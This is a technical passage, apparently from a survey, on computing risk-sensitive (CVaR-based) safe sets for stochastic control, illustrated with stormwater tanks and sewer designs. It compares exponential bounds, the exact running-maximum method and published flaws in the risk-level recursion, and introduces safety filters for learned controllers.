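The stormwater example again has two connected tanks, with γ = 22. Chapman and colleagues computed V_0 and the corresponding policy. They then estimated the CVaR of G under this policy and collected the starting states whose estimate met the threshold. The computed inner approximation contained between 66.0% and 84.4% of the states in the estimated set.

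These percentages show how much of the safe set the inequalities miss for one particular policy. The true safe set allows a different policy for each α and starting state, so, apart from estimation error, it contains every state in the estimated set and perhaps others. The inner approximation's share of the true set can therefore be lower than 66.0% to 84.4%, but not higher. For example, if the policy's own set covered 90% of the true set, the range would be 59% to 76%.

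The estimated set can help identify safe states that U(α, r) misses. If a state is outside U(α, r) but its simulated CVaR is clearly below r, it probably belongs in the safe set, because the simulated policy meets the limit. This evidence is statistical, and it is weak when α is very small because few simulated runs fall in the tail. A designer could use the theorem for states inside U(α, r) and simulation for the additional states.

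How much the choice of policy matters depends on what the controller can do. In the September 2019 paper's comparison of CVaR with the exponential criterion, there was little room for improvement in two gravity-fed tanks, where moving from an almost neutral policy to an almost worst-case one lowered the average of the worst 1% of summed overflows by only about 0.02. In the temperature system, planning with CVaR helped substantially from a start at 20.1 °C, but much less from 20.5 °C, where the controller could do little to prevent high temperatures. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison used summed violations and a much smaller exponent. It suggests that the inequalities are the main source of loss in the tanks, while the choice of policy could also cause some loss in a thermostat.

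The bound's looseness can also distort comparisons between designs. Chapman, Fauß and Smith calculated how much the safe set grows when a pump replaces the valve. At α = 0.05 and r = 1 ft, the increase was 210% with the exact method and 360% with the bound. This may be partly because the bound gives a smaller safe set for the original design, so the same gain is a larger percentage. They recommend using the bound to screen for promising designs to study more closely.

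### A separate allowance for every step

In the paper that introduced the exponential bound, Chapman and colleagues propose a second definition of safe sets that does not use γ. It replaces CVaR with a new risk measure that restricts the adversary more. Under CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of a whole run by up to 1/α, and may apply that entire factor at a single step. The new measure lets the adversary multiply the probability of each step's disturbance by at most α^(−1/N), where N is the number of steps.

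Over N steps these factors multiply to at most 1/α, so every reweighting that the new measure permits is also possible under CVaR. The adversary may also leave all probabilities unchanged. For any cost Y, the new measure ρ therefore lies between the mean and CVaR:

E[Y] ≤ ρ_α(Y) ≤ CVaR_α(Y).

It is also coherent, because it is a maximum of expected values over a fixed set of reweightings.

Because the allowance is the same at every step, the controller doesn't need to track how much of it remains. The recursion runs on the physical state alone:

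V_N(x) = c(x), and V_t(x) = c(x) + min over u of max over ξ of E[ ξ(w) · V_{t+1}(f(x, u, w)) ],

where 0 ≤ ξ(w) ≤ α^(−1/N) and E[ξ] = 1. By the reweighting formula, each inner maximum is a CVaR at level α^(1/N). The measure is thus a nested CVaR with a mild level at each step, chosen so that the levels multiply to α.

For the total rise in the two-step toy pond at α = 0.05, the mean is 0.30 ft, the new measure is 1.34 ft and CVaR is 2.84 ft. With more steps, the cap on each one falls towards 1. Over 48 steps it is 1.064, so the adversary can raise a 1% probability in one step only to 1.064%. If a pond's outlet has a 1% chance of blocking in the first step, and a blockage causes 3 ft of accumulated overflow, the CVaR of the overflow at α = 0.05 is 0.6 ft. The new measure is 0.13 ft if the run has two steps and 0.032 ft if it has 48, barely above the mean of 0.03 ft. Dividing the same run into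 shorter steps can therefore make a single rare failure look less risky. Risks that build up gradually should suffer less from this, since the adversary can raise their probabilities at every step.

A set based on this measure also errs in the opposite direction from the exponential bound. Since ρ is never larger than CVaR, the set contains every state that meets the CVaR limit on the same cost, and possibly some that don't. The set can therefore be used to rule states out, but not to guarantee that the tail average is acceptable.

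The recursion also requires costs that add up over time, because it takes the present cost c(x) outside the risk measure, which can't be done when the total cost is a maximum over time. For a storm tank, the second definition therefore limits the accumulated overflow, while the exponential bound still covers the peak water level.

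## Computing the sets exactly by tracking the running maximum, 2021 and 2022

The exponential bound gives sets that are safe but often much too small, and the 2019 recursion depends on an unproved equality. In 2021 Chapman, Fauß and Smith found a method that avoids both problems. In principle it computes J_α(x), the lowest achievable CVaR of G, exactly, using one extra state variable and a search over one extra number. The final version of their paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in June 2023.

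### Swapping two minimisations

The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR_α(G) is the minimum of s + E[max(G − s, 0)]/α over all s. Finding J_α(x) means minimising this over policies as well. The smallest number in a table is the same whether one searches it by rows or by columns, so the two minimisations can change places:

J_α(x) = min over s of { s + (1/α) · min over policies of E[max(G − s, 0)] }.

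For a fixed s, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimises the expected excess of G over s. This problem no longer contains a CVaR, only an expectation, which dynamic programming can handle. The order of two minimisations can always be swapped, unlike that of the minimisation and maximisation in the 2019 algorithm.

### The high-water mark

G is still a maximum over time, so the water level alone isn't enough to choose the control. Suppose that one decision remains and s = 0. Valve setting A is certain to cause a 0.4 ft overflow, while setting B causes a 1 ft overflow with probability 30% and none otherwise. If the tank has not overflowed before, B is better because its expected maximum is 0.3 ft, compared with 0.4 ft for A. If the tank has already overflowed by 0.5 ft, A is better because it adds nothing to the maximum, while B raises the expected maximum to 0.65 ft.

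Chapman, Fauß and Smith therefore add the running maximum z, the largest violation so far, to the state. It works like the high-water mark on a harbour wall. It starts at a, the lowest value g can take, and after each step becomes the larger of its old value and g(x). When g depends only on the state, the recursion for a fixed s is

J^s_N(x, z) = max( max(g(x), z) − s, 0 ), and

J^s_t(x, z) = min over u of E[ J^s_{t+1}( f(x, u, w), max(g(x), z) ) ].

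All the cost comes at the end, as the excess of the final high-water mark over s. The earlier steps only pass the mark along. If g takes values between a and b, the risk-sensitive safe set is

S(α, r) = { x : min over s from a to b of [ s + J^s_0(x, a)/α ] ≤ r }.

As with the exponential bound, the recursion does not depend on α or r, so the stored values of J^s_0 give the sets for any α and r.

The theorem requires the violation measure to be bounded and continuous, and the set of controls to be compact, which for a valve means a closed range of positions or a finite list of settings. The dynamics must also be continuous, as must any dependence of the disturbance's distribution on the state and control. These conditions ensure that a best policy exists. The theorem covers stormwater ponds because it allows nonlinear dynamics, nonconvex violation measures and non-Gaussian noise.

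The conditions exclude some natural choices. The indicator that equals 1 outside K and 0 inside jumps at the boundary, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A pump that switches on abruptly at a certain water level would also violate the continuity requirement. In their example, Chapman, Fauß and Smith make the pump's flow increase gradually over two inches of water level.

### The storm tree again

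In the storm tree, where reapplying CVaR after mild weather leads to the wrong decision, α is 0.6. A storm has probability 0.5 and a cost of 10. In mild weather the controller chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble with a 0.2 probability of a cost of 9. Each run has only one cost, so tracking the running maximum has no effect, and the correct decision comes entirely from the outer search over s.

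At s = 4, the storm has an excess of 6. In mild weather, the sure cost has an excess of 0 and the gamble has an expected excess of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the controller takes the sure cost. The expected excess over both branches is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so the value is 4 + 3/0.6 = 9.0, which is correct.

| s | Excess after a storm | Excess of the sure cost | Expected excess of the gamble | Choice | Value |
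|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 1.8 | Gamble | 9.83 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | Gamble | 9.83 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Sure cost | 9.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | Sure cost | 9.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Either | 9.83 |

With s fixed at 4, the sure cost still has the lower excess after mild weather, so the controller's best choice does not change.

The values in the last column stay at 9.83 until s reaches 2.75, fall to 9.0 at s = 4, and then rise. The expression is convex in s for any single policy, but the minimum over several policies usually isn't. A search that starts at s = 1 and moves only if the value decreases nearby would stop at 9.83, because the values there are constant. Trying values of s across the whole range from a to b is therefore safer.

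Using a grid of trial values for s adds little error by itself. Moving from the best s up to the next grid point raises the first term by at most the grid spacing and cannot raise the expected excess. With values 0.1 ft apart, the computed CVaR is therefore at most 0.1 ft too high at any α, and overestimating it is cautious. Errors in the expected excess matter more because the formula divides them by α. At α = 0.00005, the smallest level in the sewer study, an error of 0.0001 ft becomes 2 ft.

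### Running the policy

Before the run, the designer picks α, looks up the best s for the actual starting state, and loads the control table for that s. The operator then sets the high-water mark z to a and repeats three steps:

1. Look up the control for the current time, state and high-water mark, and apply it.
2. Raise z to g(x) if the current violation exceeds it.
3. Observe the new state and move on to the next time step.

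The operator has to remember only z in addition to the time and the current state, and can update z by reading a gauge on the tank wall. The 2019 policy also needed one extra number, the current risk level, but updating it required the adversary's solution for each disturbance.

The value of s stays fixed throughout the run, so the policy is still precommitted. Two operators whose tanks now have the same levels and high-water marks may act differently if the tanks started at different levels, because their values of s may differ.

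### An earlier method for costs that add up

Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 paper, *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, had already made the same swap for costs that add up over time. Their method adds the threshold s as a state variable, which shrinks as costs arrive. Without discounting, a controller that starts with a threshold of 10 and incurs a cost of 3 has 7 left, and later costs count only to the extent that their total exceeds 7. Bäuerle and Ott prove that a controller who knows the state and the remaining threshold gains nothing from knowing more about the past.

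They also show that fixing the threshold s rather than α avoids time inconsistency. If the decision maker updates s as costs arrive, the rest of the optimal policy remains optimal for the updated threshold.

Chapman, Fauß and Smith drew on this line of work but needed different proofs, because an integral can be exchanged with a sum but not, in general, with a maximum. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) also cites Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, where maximum costs are standard, as an inspiration for the method.

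In Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 method, different starting thresholds are different starting points in the same table, so one calculation covers them all. Chapman, Fauß and Smith lose this convenience because they repeat the whole recursion for each s, although they can run the repetitions in parallel.

The repetition isn't actually necessary. The excess max(G − s, 0) equals max(G, s) − s, and max(G, s) is simply the final high-water mark of a run in which the mark started at s. In the valve example, a past overflow of 0.5 ft with s = 0 leads to the same choice as no past overflow with s = 0.5. It is therefore enough to minimise the expected final mark once, for every starting mark m:

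M_N(x, m) = max(g(x), m), and M_t(x, m) = min over u of E[ M_{t+1}( f(x, u, w), max(g(x), m) ) ].

The lowest CVaR then follows from

J_α(x) = min over s of { s + (M_0(x, s) − s)/α }.

In the storm tree, M_0 at s = 4 is the average of 10 and 4, which is 7, and 4 + (7 − 4)/0.6 is again 9.0. If the designer tries 21 values of s, this form needs about 1/21 of the computation.

### Four designs for a sewer system

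Chapman, Fauß and Smith tested their method on a problem from older cities such as Toronto and San Francisco, where some sewers carry both sewage and storm water. These combined sewers take everything to a treatment plant in dry weather, but in heavy rain the flow can exceed their capacity, and a regulator then diverts part of the untreated mixture into a river or lake.

The model has two tanks that collect runoff, connected by a valve. Tank 2 also drains into a separate storm sewer, which is harmless. Water above 3 ft in tank 1 or 4 ft in tank 2 spills into the combined sewer. The violation measure is the larger of the two excess heights, or zero if neither tank is too full, and the model caps it at 2 ft. A run lasts one hour, divided into 20 three-minute steps. The runoff has a mean of 12.2 cubic feet per second and a positive skew, so unusually high values are more extreme than unusually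 low ones.

They compared the original system with three modifications:

- a pump in place of the valve, which can move up to 10 cubic feet per second in either direction;
- an outlet that drains tank 1 into a storm sewer;
- a tank 2 with 20% more surface area.

The table shows how much the safe set grows relative to the original system for r = 1 ft, measured by the number of grid states. The bound is the exponential one with γ = 20.

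| α | Pump, exact | Pump, bound | Outlet, exact | Outlet, bound | Larger tank, exact | Larger tank, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% | 260% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 34% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 210% | 360% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 71% | 130% |
| 0.005 | 310% | 510% | 5.9% | 7.2% | 110% | 190% |
| 0.0005 | 490% | 760% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 180% | 280% |
| 0.00005 | 900% | 1,400% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 330% | 530% |

The bound overestimates the benefit of the pump and the larger tank at every α, by a factor of nearly three at α = 0.99 and between 1.5 and 1.9 at the other levels. It underestimates the benefit of the outlet at four of the five levels. Still, both methods rank the pump first, the larger tank second and the outlet last at every α, which supports using the bound to screen designs.

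The percentages for the pump and the larger tank rise steeply as α falls, partly because the original system's safe set shrinks. To judge a pump's value, a city would need the sizes of the sets as well as their ratios.

The ranking makes physical sense. Each tank receives the same runoff in the model, but tank 2 has a third of tank 1's surface area. At the mean runoff with no outflow, the water rises by 0.22 ft per step in tank 2 and 0.07 ft in tank 1, so tank 2 is probably the bottleneck. Enlarging tank 2 slows its rise, and a pump can move water from it back into tank 1 at about 80% of the mean runoff rate. An outlet in tank 1 does little when tank 2 starts nearly full, and the boundaries of the computed sets for the outlet design and the original system overlap there.

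The sets also differ in shape, and the bound preserves these differences. With the outlet, the set extends to higher levels in tank 1, and with the larger tank it extends to higher levels in tank 2. With the pump, the sets are closer to rectangles, so the highest acceptable level in one tank depends less on the level in the other. An operator could use these shapes to decide, for instance, which tank to empty first before a storm.

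Chapman, Fauß and Smith suggest using the method alongside existing rules, which often require a design to keep its outflow below a limit in one prescribed storm. The results for extreme levels of α need some caution because runoff in the model is again independent from step to step, so the total over 20 steps has a standard deviation of only about 6% of its mean. At α = 0.00005, the tail consists of the worst one in 20,000 sequences of independent draws, which may be quite different from the worst one in 20,000 real storms.

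### What a third tank would cost

The exact calculation for all four designs took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores. The exponential bound takes about ten minutes per design on a laptop, so the exact calculation used roughly a thousand times as many core-hours. This ratio somewhat overstates the bound's advantage, because Chapman, Fauß and Smith tried about a dozen values of γ. They also made little attempt to optimise either program.

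In both methods, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. With levels 0.1 ft apart, a tank that can hold 5 ft of water has 51 possible levels and one that can hold 6 ft has 61, for 3,111 combinations. Adding a high-water mark with 21 possible values raises the number of grid points to 65,331, and repeating the recursion for 21 values of s brings the total to about 1.4 million per time step.

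A third tank with 51 levels would multiply all of this by 51. A calculation that takes 81 hours with two tanks would take nearly six months with three and about 24 years with four, even if the extra valves added no further choices. Calculating all values of s at once would save a factor of 21, which is less than the factor of 51 added by one more tank. Tracking the running maximum adds comparatively little computation, since it requires only one extra variable however many tanks there are.

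### No final time

The figure of 81 hours comes from Wei and colleagues, who extended the method to runs without an end. G is then the supremum of the violation over all time. They start from the excess itself and apply the same update again and again:

v_0(x, z) = max(z − s, 0), and v_{n+1}(x, z) = min over u of E[ v_n( f(x, u, w), max(g(x), z) ) ].

v_n is the lowest expected excess over n steps. It never decreases as n grows, because a longer run can only raise the running maximum, and it can't exceed b − s, so it converges. Wei and colleagues prove that the limit is the lowest expected excess over infinite time, and that some best policy depends only on the state and the running maximum. The operator therefore needs only one table over infinite time, whereas a finite run needs a separate table for every step because the best control can also depend on how much time remains.

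The choice of v_0 matters because the equation v(x, z) = min over u of E[ v(f(x, u, w), max(g(x), z)) ] has more than one solution. The limit satisfies it, but so does any constant function, including zero. An iteration that starts from the wrong function can therefore converge to a meaningless solution.

Wei and colleagues used a similar pair of tanks with a much lower mean runoff of 2 cubic feet per second. They stopped after 300 updates on 32 cores, when the last 20 had changed the estimated CVaR by less than 0.005 ft at every starting level.

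Since v_n approaches its limit from below, stopping early gives a CVaR that is too low and a safe set that is too large, so it includes unsafe states. A small recent change doesn't guarantee that the limit is close. Suppose a tank has a one-in-a-million chance of overflowing by 3 ft at each step and otherwise never overflows. After 300 steps its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.018 ft, and the last 20 steps contributed only 0.0012 ft, so the calculation would stop. But the tank is certain to overflow eventually, so the true CVaR over infinite time is 3 ft.

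In that example the CVaR is 3 ft at every α, including α = 1, because every run contains the overflow. As with the probability of staying in K forever, rare disturbances are bound to occur eventually, so average and worst outcomes differ less. For a sewer, a long but finite period such as a rainy season seems more useful.

### Beyond grids

Chapman, Fauß and Smith proposed handling larger systems by using extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large observations) or by approximating the value function. Wei and colleagues added methods that use simulation to improve a policy, intended for city-wide water networks.

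Arsenault, Wang and Chapman (2022), in *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory*, took up the first idea. For many distributions, the part above a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. They fit this distribution to the largest observed costs and use its CVaR to compute a measure of tail risk, the expected amount by which costs exceed their mean within the worst fraction α of outcomes. Their experiments used fewer than 50 samples, and they also applied the method to overflow volumes from combined sewers across Canada.

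The method uses only one cost per run and needs no model of the system, so a network with 50 tanks is no harder than one with two. But it only evaluates a given policy, from one starting state at a time. That may be enough for a designer who cares only whether a network that starts empty is safe, but mapping the whole safe set would require testing a huge number of starting states.

Approximating the value function replaces the grid with a formula or neural network that has far fewer parameters. *Value function approximations for risk-averse linear-quadratic optimal control* (2026) tests several such approximations on a linear system with ten state variables and five controls, where the cost is a total rather than a maximum violation. In 50,000 simulated runs per controller, all of them made high total costs much less likely than a standard controller that minimises the expected cost. The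 system was too large to compute the true optimum, so the simulations only compare the controllers with each other and don't show how much risk an optimal one would remove.

The extra state variable also makes it harder for algorithms to learn by trial and error. In Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 recursion, as in the one for the high-water mark, every cost arrives at the end, so the algorithm gets no feedback along the way. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, also point out that with discounting and an infinite horizon, the 2011 recursion has zero as its only bounded solution. The correct solution is unbounded, and the iteration finds it only from a carefully restricted set of starting functions.

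They fix this by subtracting a known term from the value function, which spreads the final cost over the steps that cause it. The new recursion has only one bounded solution, the correct one, and the iteration converges to it from any bounded starting point. They put the extra variable on a grid, prove bounds on the resulting error, and obtain policies for all risk levels in one run.

Muni and colleagues treat cumulative rewards, but the first part of the idea also works for a maximum. The cost of each step can be the increase in the running maximum's excess over s, and these costs add up to the final excess. Without a discount factor, however, adding a constant to a solution gives another solution, so the choice of starting function still matters.

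Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, has also used running maxima. *To the Max* (2024) describes agents that maximise the expected value of their largest reward, and adds the largest reward so far, adjusted for discounting, to the state. It also derives rules for gradually improving a policy by changing its parameters, which does not require a grid. Minimising the expected high-water mark is the counterpart of this problem, so similar training could in principle produce policies for networks with many tanks.

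As in the earlier tank simulations, a starting state is safe if such a policy keeps the CVaR at or below r, even if the policy is not optimal. A CVaR above r would not show that the state is unsafe, because a better policy may exist.

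## Why the risk-level algorithm fails: findings of 2023 and 2025

In 2019 Chapman and colleagues conjectured that their recursion, which tracks the current risk level, was exact. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) disproved this conjecture with an example that needs only one decision. The paper also gives a short new proof that the CVaR decomposition behind the recursion is correct for any fixed policy. The error appears when the recursion also has to choose the policy.

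Their result contradicts two theorems in the 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues. It also affects later work that relied on those theorems, including a motion planner for automated vehicles.

### One decision at α = 0.5

Hau and colleagues state their example in rewards. Subtracting each reward from 100 and dividing the result by 100 gives costs, which can represent feet of overflow. CVaR shifts and scales along with the costs, so the comparison stays the same.

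A long storm and a short storm are equally likely. In a short storm the pond overflows by 0.9 ft whatever the operator does. In a long storm the operator chooses between a certain overflow of 1 ft and a gamble with a 40% chance of a 1.5 ft overflow and a 60% chance of none.

With the sure overflow, the worst half of runs is the long storms, so the CVaR is 1.00 ft. With the gamble, the worst half is the 20% of runs that reach 1.5 ft and another 30% at 0.9 ft, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.9)/0.5 = 1.14 ft. The lowest achievable CVaR is therefore 1.00 ft.

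The recursion lets an adversary divide the risk level between the two storms. If the long storm gets level y, the short storm gets 1 − y, because the two levels must average 0.5. In this example, y is also the long storm's weight in the reweighted average. The table shows that average, in feet, for several values of y.

| Risk level y after a long storm | Gamble | Sure overflow | Lower of the two |
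|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Highest in the column | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

In the definition of the safe set, the operator commits to a plan before the adversary divides the risk level. The adversary can then pick the highest number in that plan's column, so the operator compares 1.14 with 1.00 and chooses the sure overflow. The recursion instead finds the better action for each value of y before the adversary chooses among the results, so it returns 0.96 ft, which no plan achieves.

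The lower number in any row is at most the number in the sure column, which is at most 1.00. The same argument works for the gamble, so the recursion's answer can't exceed the CVaR of either plan. With more steps, values that are too low at later steps can only lower the values at earlier steps. An exact solution of the recursion therefore equals or understates the true optimal cost.

### A finer grid, a coin and a half-open gate

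The numbers above involve no rounding, so a finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. With only the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, and straight lines between them as in the 2019 algorithm, the recursion gives 0.95 ft. Adding more levels raises the result to 0.96 ft but no further.

Hau and colleagues show that randomised policies bring no benefit here, although in many games a player can make up for having to move first by choosing at random. If the operator takes the gamble in a randomly chosen 10% of long storms, the CVaR rises from 1.00 to 1.014 ft. The adversary reweights complete outcomes, including the result of the random choice, and can put extra weight on the runs where that choice led to a flood.

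If the control has intermediate settings, the CVaR can match the recursion's answer. Suppose the operator can set a gate one tenth of the way from the sure option to the gamble, and the overflow in each case also moves one tenth of the way. A long storm then causes 1.05 ft of overflow with probability 40% and 0.9 ft with probability 60%. The CVaR is (0.2 × 1.05 + 0.3 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.96 ft, the same as the recursion's answer.

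Chapman and colleagues' September 2019 theorem for convex problems covers this situation. The 2023 example does not contradict it, because a choice between two separate actions is not a convex set of controls. The proof still seems to need more care for problems with several steps. It treats the cost as convex in the policy, but later controls react to states that earlier controls have changed, which can make the cost nonconvex. By the time the work appeared in a journal, they were describing the 2015 algorithm as solving the problem only approximately.

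### Unsafe states in the computed set

If the designer sets r = 0.98 ft in the storm example, the recursion puts the starting state in the safe set even though no policy meets the limit. This error is more dangerous than leaving a safe state out of the set.

The sum of exponentials in the 2019 algorithm tends to make the set too small, which gives some protection but may not be enough. Suppose only the final moment contributes noticeably to the sum, and the exponent m is 1 per foot. After conversion back to feet, the recursion gives about 0.98 ft, still below the true 1.00 ft. With m = 10, the value used in the pond test, the error disappears in this example, because the exponential weights 1.5 ft so much more heavily than 1 ft that the sure overflow is better at every risk level.

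With other numbers, the error would reappear at m = 10, but converting the result to feet makes it smaller. If the recursion returned half the correct cost, the result would be too low by log(2)/10, or about 0.07 ft.

The pond test could not have revealed the min-max error, because one policy was best throughout. In the harder test with two connected tanks, some computed sets did not lie inside the simulated ones, which Chapman and colleagues attributed to numerical error. The min-max error would push the sets in the same direction, and the published results don't distinguish between the two causes.

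If the designer's limit applies to the total cost itself, an exact solution of the recursion can still rule states out, because whenever the recursion's value is above the limit, the true value is too.

### A policy that misses its own forecast

A second example from Hau and colleagues shows that the recursion can also choose the wrong policy. Again α is 0.5. Converted to costs, the example has a cost of 4 with probability 0.5, whatever the controller does. Otherwise the controller has three options:

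- a big gamble, which costs 12 with probability 25% and nothing otherwise;
- a sure cost of 6;
- a small gamble, which costs 7 or 2 with equal probability.

Measured from the start, the CVaR is 6.0 with the big gamble, 6.0 with the sure cost and 5.5 with the small gamble. The recursion never chooses the small gamble, because the sure cost is better at risk levels up to 0.5 and the big gamble is better at higher levels. The small gamble is a good compromise while the adversary can still change the division, but it is never the best response once the division is made. The recursion reports a value of 5.0 and returns a policy whose actual value is 6.0.

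The recursion would therefore include a state that no policy can make safe when the limit is 5.2. If the limit is 5.5, the state belongs in the set, but an operator who follows the computed policy exceeds the limit.

The shortfall has no upper bound. Suppose the big gamble costs 6 + k with probability 25% and 6 − k otherwise, where negative costs are gains. Setting k = 6 gives the original numbers. For larger k, the recursion still returns 5.0, while the big gamble's actual CVaR is 4.5 + k/4. At k = 20 the CVaR is 9.5, although choosing the sure cost would have kept the cost of every run at or below 6.

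How much of this harm occurs depends on which of two tied actions is selected. The adversary chooses a risk level of 0.5 for the branch with the decision, and at that level the big gamble and the sure cost are equally good. The storm example has a similar tie at 0.6. In a problem with one decision and finitely many actions, the error requires such a tie. For any fixed plan, the adversary's result is a concave function of the division, so a local peak is also the highest point. If one action were strictly better at the adversary's preferred division, that action's own curve would peak there, and the order of the two choices would not matter. When there is a tie, rounding on a computer may determine which action ends up in the table.

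### The evaluation gap

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) investigates the cause of these failures through the simpler question of whether the recursion correctly computes the CVaR of following a fixed table that lists an action for each state and risk level. It shows that the recursion sometimes gets this value wrong, and calls the difference between the recursion's value and the actual CVaR the evaluation gap. It also proves that, when CVaR is measured on costs, the recursion can underestimate the actual value but never overestimate it.

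This is consistent with the theorem that the decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, because the table's actions depend on the risk level, which the adversary sets. When the recursion evaluates the table, the adversary can't shift weight between branches without also changing the actions the controller is assumed to take.

In the second example, the computed table assigns the sure cost to risk levels up to 0.5 and the big gamble to higher levels. During operation the level stays at 0.5, so the controller always takes the sure cost, and every run in the worst half costs 6. To represent this tail, the recursion would have to give the branch with the decision a level of 1. But at level 1 the table assigns the big gamble, which costs only 3 on average. In the recursion, the adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing level 1 for that branch, and the computed value is 5.0 instead of 6.0.

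Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. They take the reweighting of complete runs that gives the true CVaR and try to assign a risk level to every partial history. The assignment has to meet three conditions:

- It starts at α, and at the end of each run it equals α times that run's weighting factor.
- At every step, the average of the possible next levels equals the current level.
- At every assigned level, the table prescribes the action that the controller actually took.

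The gap is zero exactly when at least one optimal reweighting allows an assignment that meets all three conditions. In the example, the first two conditions require a level of 1 at the decision, while the third requires 0.5 or less.

A policy that ignores the risk level, such as keeping the pond's valve permanently open, always passes because the third condition then holds automatically. Some policies that depend on the risk level also pass. In the same example, one table chooses the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the sure cost below 0.5. Its reported value matches its actual value of 5.5, which is the best possible. The recursion doesn't choose this table because the faulty one has a lower reported value.

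### One table for every starting risk level

The 2015 method was appealing partly because a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every α. Godbout and Durand prove that a single table of the best policies for every α may not exist, whatever algorithm is used. Their proof uses the second example again. The table below gives the CVaR of each option for three starting values of α, the risk level that the best option requires at the decision, and the threshold s that the running-maximum method would use.

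| Starting α | Big gamble | Sure cost | Small gamble | Best option | Risk level at the decision | Threshold s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | Sure cost | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.50 | Small gamble | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 5.00 | Big gamble | 0.5 | 0 |

All three controllers reach the same state with the same risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action. A table indexed by state and risk level can store only one of them. The conflict extends beyond these three values because the best option changes at α = 0.375 and α = 0.6875, and the required levels overlap over wide ranges.

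Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each starting risk level that matters. They say methods that track accumulated reward have the same restriction, which seems too harsh. The thresholds 6, 4 and 0 differ, so a table indexed by state and threshold can hold all three actions. At s = 4, for example, the expected excess is 2 for the big gamble, 2 for the sure cost and 1.5 for the small gamble, so the method correctly selects the small gamble. The designer still has to look up the right starting threshold for each α.

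### Methods without the error

The exact method, which tracks the running maximum, avoids the error because it only swaps the order of two minimisations. In the storm example it gives the correct 1.00 ft. Hau and colleagues note that their result does not affect methods that track accumulated reward for this same reason, which also applies when the extra variable is a running maximum.

The exponential bound avoids it too, because it holds for each policy separately and leaves only an expected cost to minimise.

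Hau and colleagues also tested the approach on other risk measures. For Value-at-Risk (VaR), a decomposition by risk level works even when the algorithm chooses the policy. When the problem is stated in costs, the decomposition takes a minimum over ways to divide the risk level, and this minimum can be swapped with the minimum over policies. This doesn't help much with safe sets, because VaR ignores severity.

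The decomposition of entropic value-at-risk that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 fails even for a fixed policy. If costs of 0 and 1 are equally likely and α = 0.75, their formula gives 0.67, while the correct value is about 0.86. Hau and colleagues derive a corrected formula for fixed policies, but the same min-max problem arises when the algorithm has to choose the policy. The exponential bound on CVaR doesn't use either formula.

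### Possible repairs

Godbout and Durand still see a practical reason to repair the risk-level method. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so one grid works for every problem, whereas accumulated rewards can grow without limit. This advantage is small for risk-sensitive safe sets, because the running maximum also stays within a fixed range when the violation measure is bounded.

They leave open whether every policy can be written as a table with no evaluation gap, and whether a designer can detect a gap without first computing the true CVaR. They do suggest comparing tables that produce the same behavior from a given α but receive different values from the recursion. When these values are costs, none can exceed the true CVaR, so if any of the tables has no gap, the highest value is correct.

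Simulating the computed policy, as in the two-tank test, would show that the forecast of 5.0 in the second example is wrong. If the limit were 5.7, the simulation would also rule out the starting state, because the computed policy gives 6.0, even though the small gamble would have met the limit.

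## Safety filters for learned controllers, and what tail risk changes

A safe set contains the states from which a suitable policy can keep a system safe. A controller learned from data or by trial and error usually follows a different policy, and it may have no safety proof. A safety filter uses the set to check each action the controller proposes. It passes on actions that meet a safety condition and replaces the others with safe ones. The first filters used worst-case safe sets. Chapman and colleagues did not test their risk-sensitive sets with learned controllers.

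### The standard filter

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. The constraint set K contains every position short of the wall, but a car at this speed and only 9 m away cannot stop in time. The safe set contains only the combinations of distance and speed from which the car can still stop. Now suppose the car is 12 m away and a learned controller picks an action every tenth of a second. The filter lets the controller hold the car's speed for two steps, which bring the car to 11 m and then 10 m. A third step would bring it to 9 m, so the filter brakes instead.

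In general, the filter applies the proposed control u if the next state f(x, u, w) lies in the safe set for every possible disturbance w. Otherwise it applies the control from a safe policy. The worst-case safe set is invariant, meaning that from any state in the set, the safe policy keeps the next state in the set too, so the filter always has a safe control available. The learned controller can therefore be untrained or badly wrong without causing a failure, as long as the model correctly describes the possible disturbances.

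*Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu et al., 2014) combined this idea with learning about the disturbances. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from measurements, with error bars on the estimate. As data accumulate, the error bars shrink, and the filter has to guard against a smaller range of disturbances. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) extended the method and tested it on small quadrotor helicopters learning to fly up and down between the floor and a 2.8 m ceiling.

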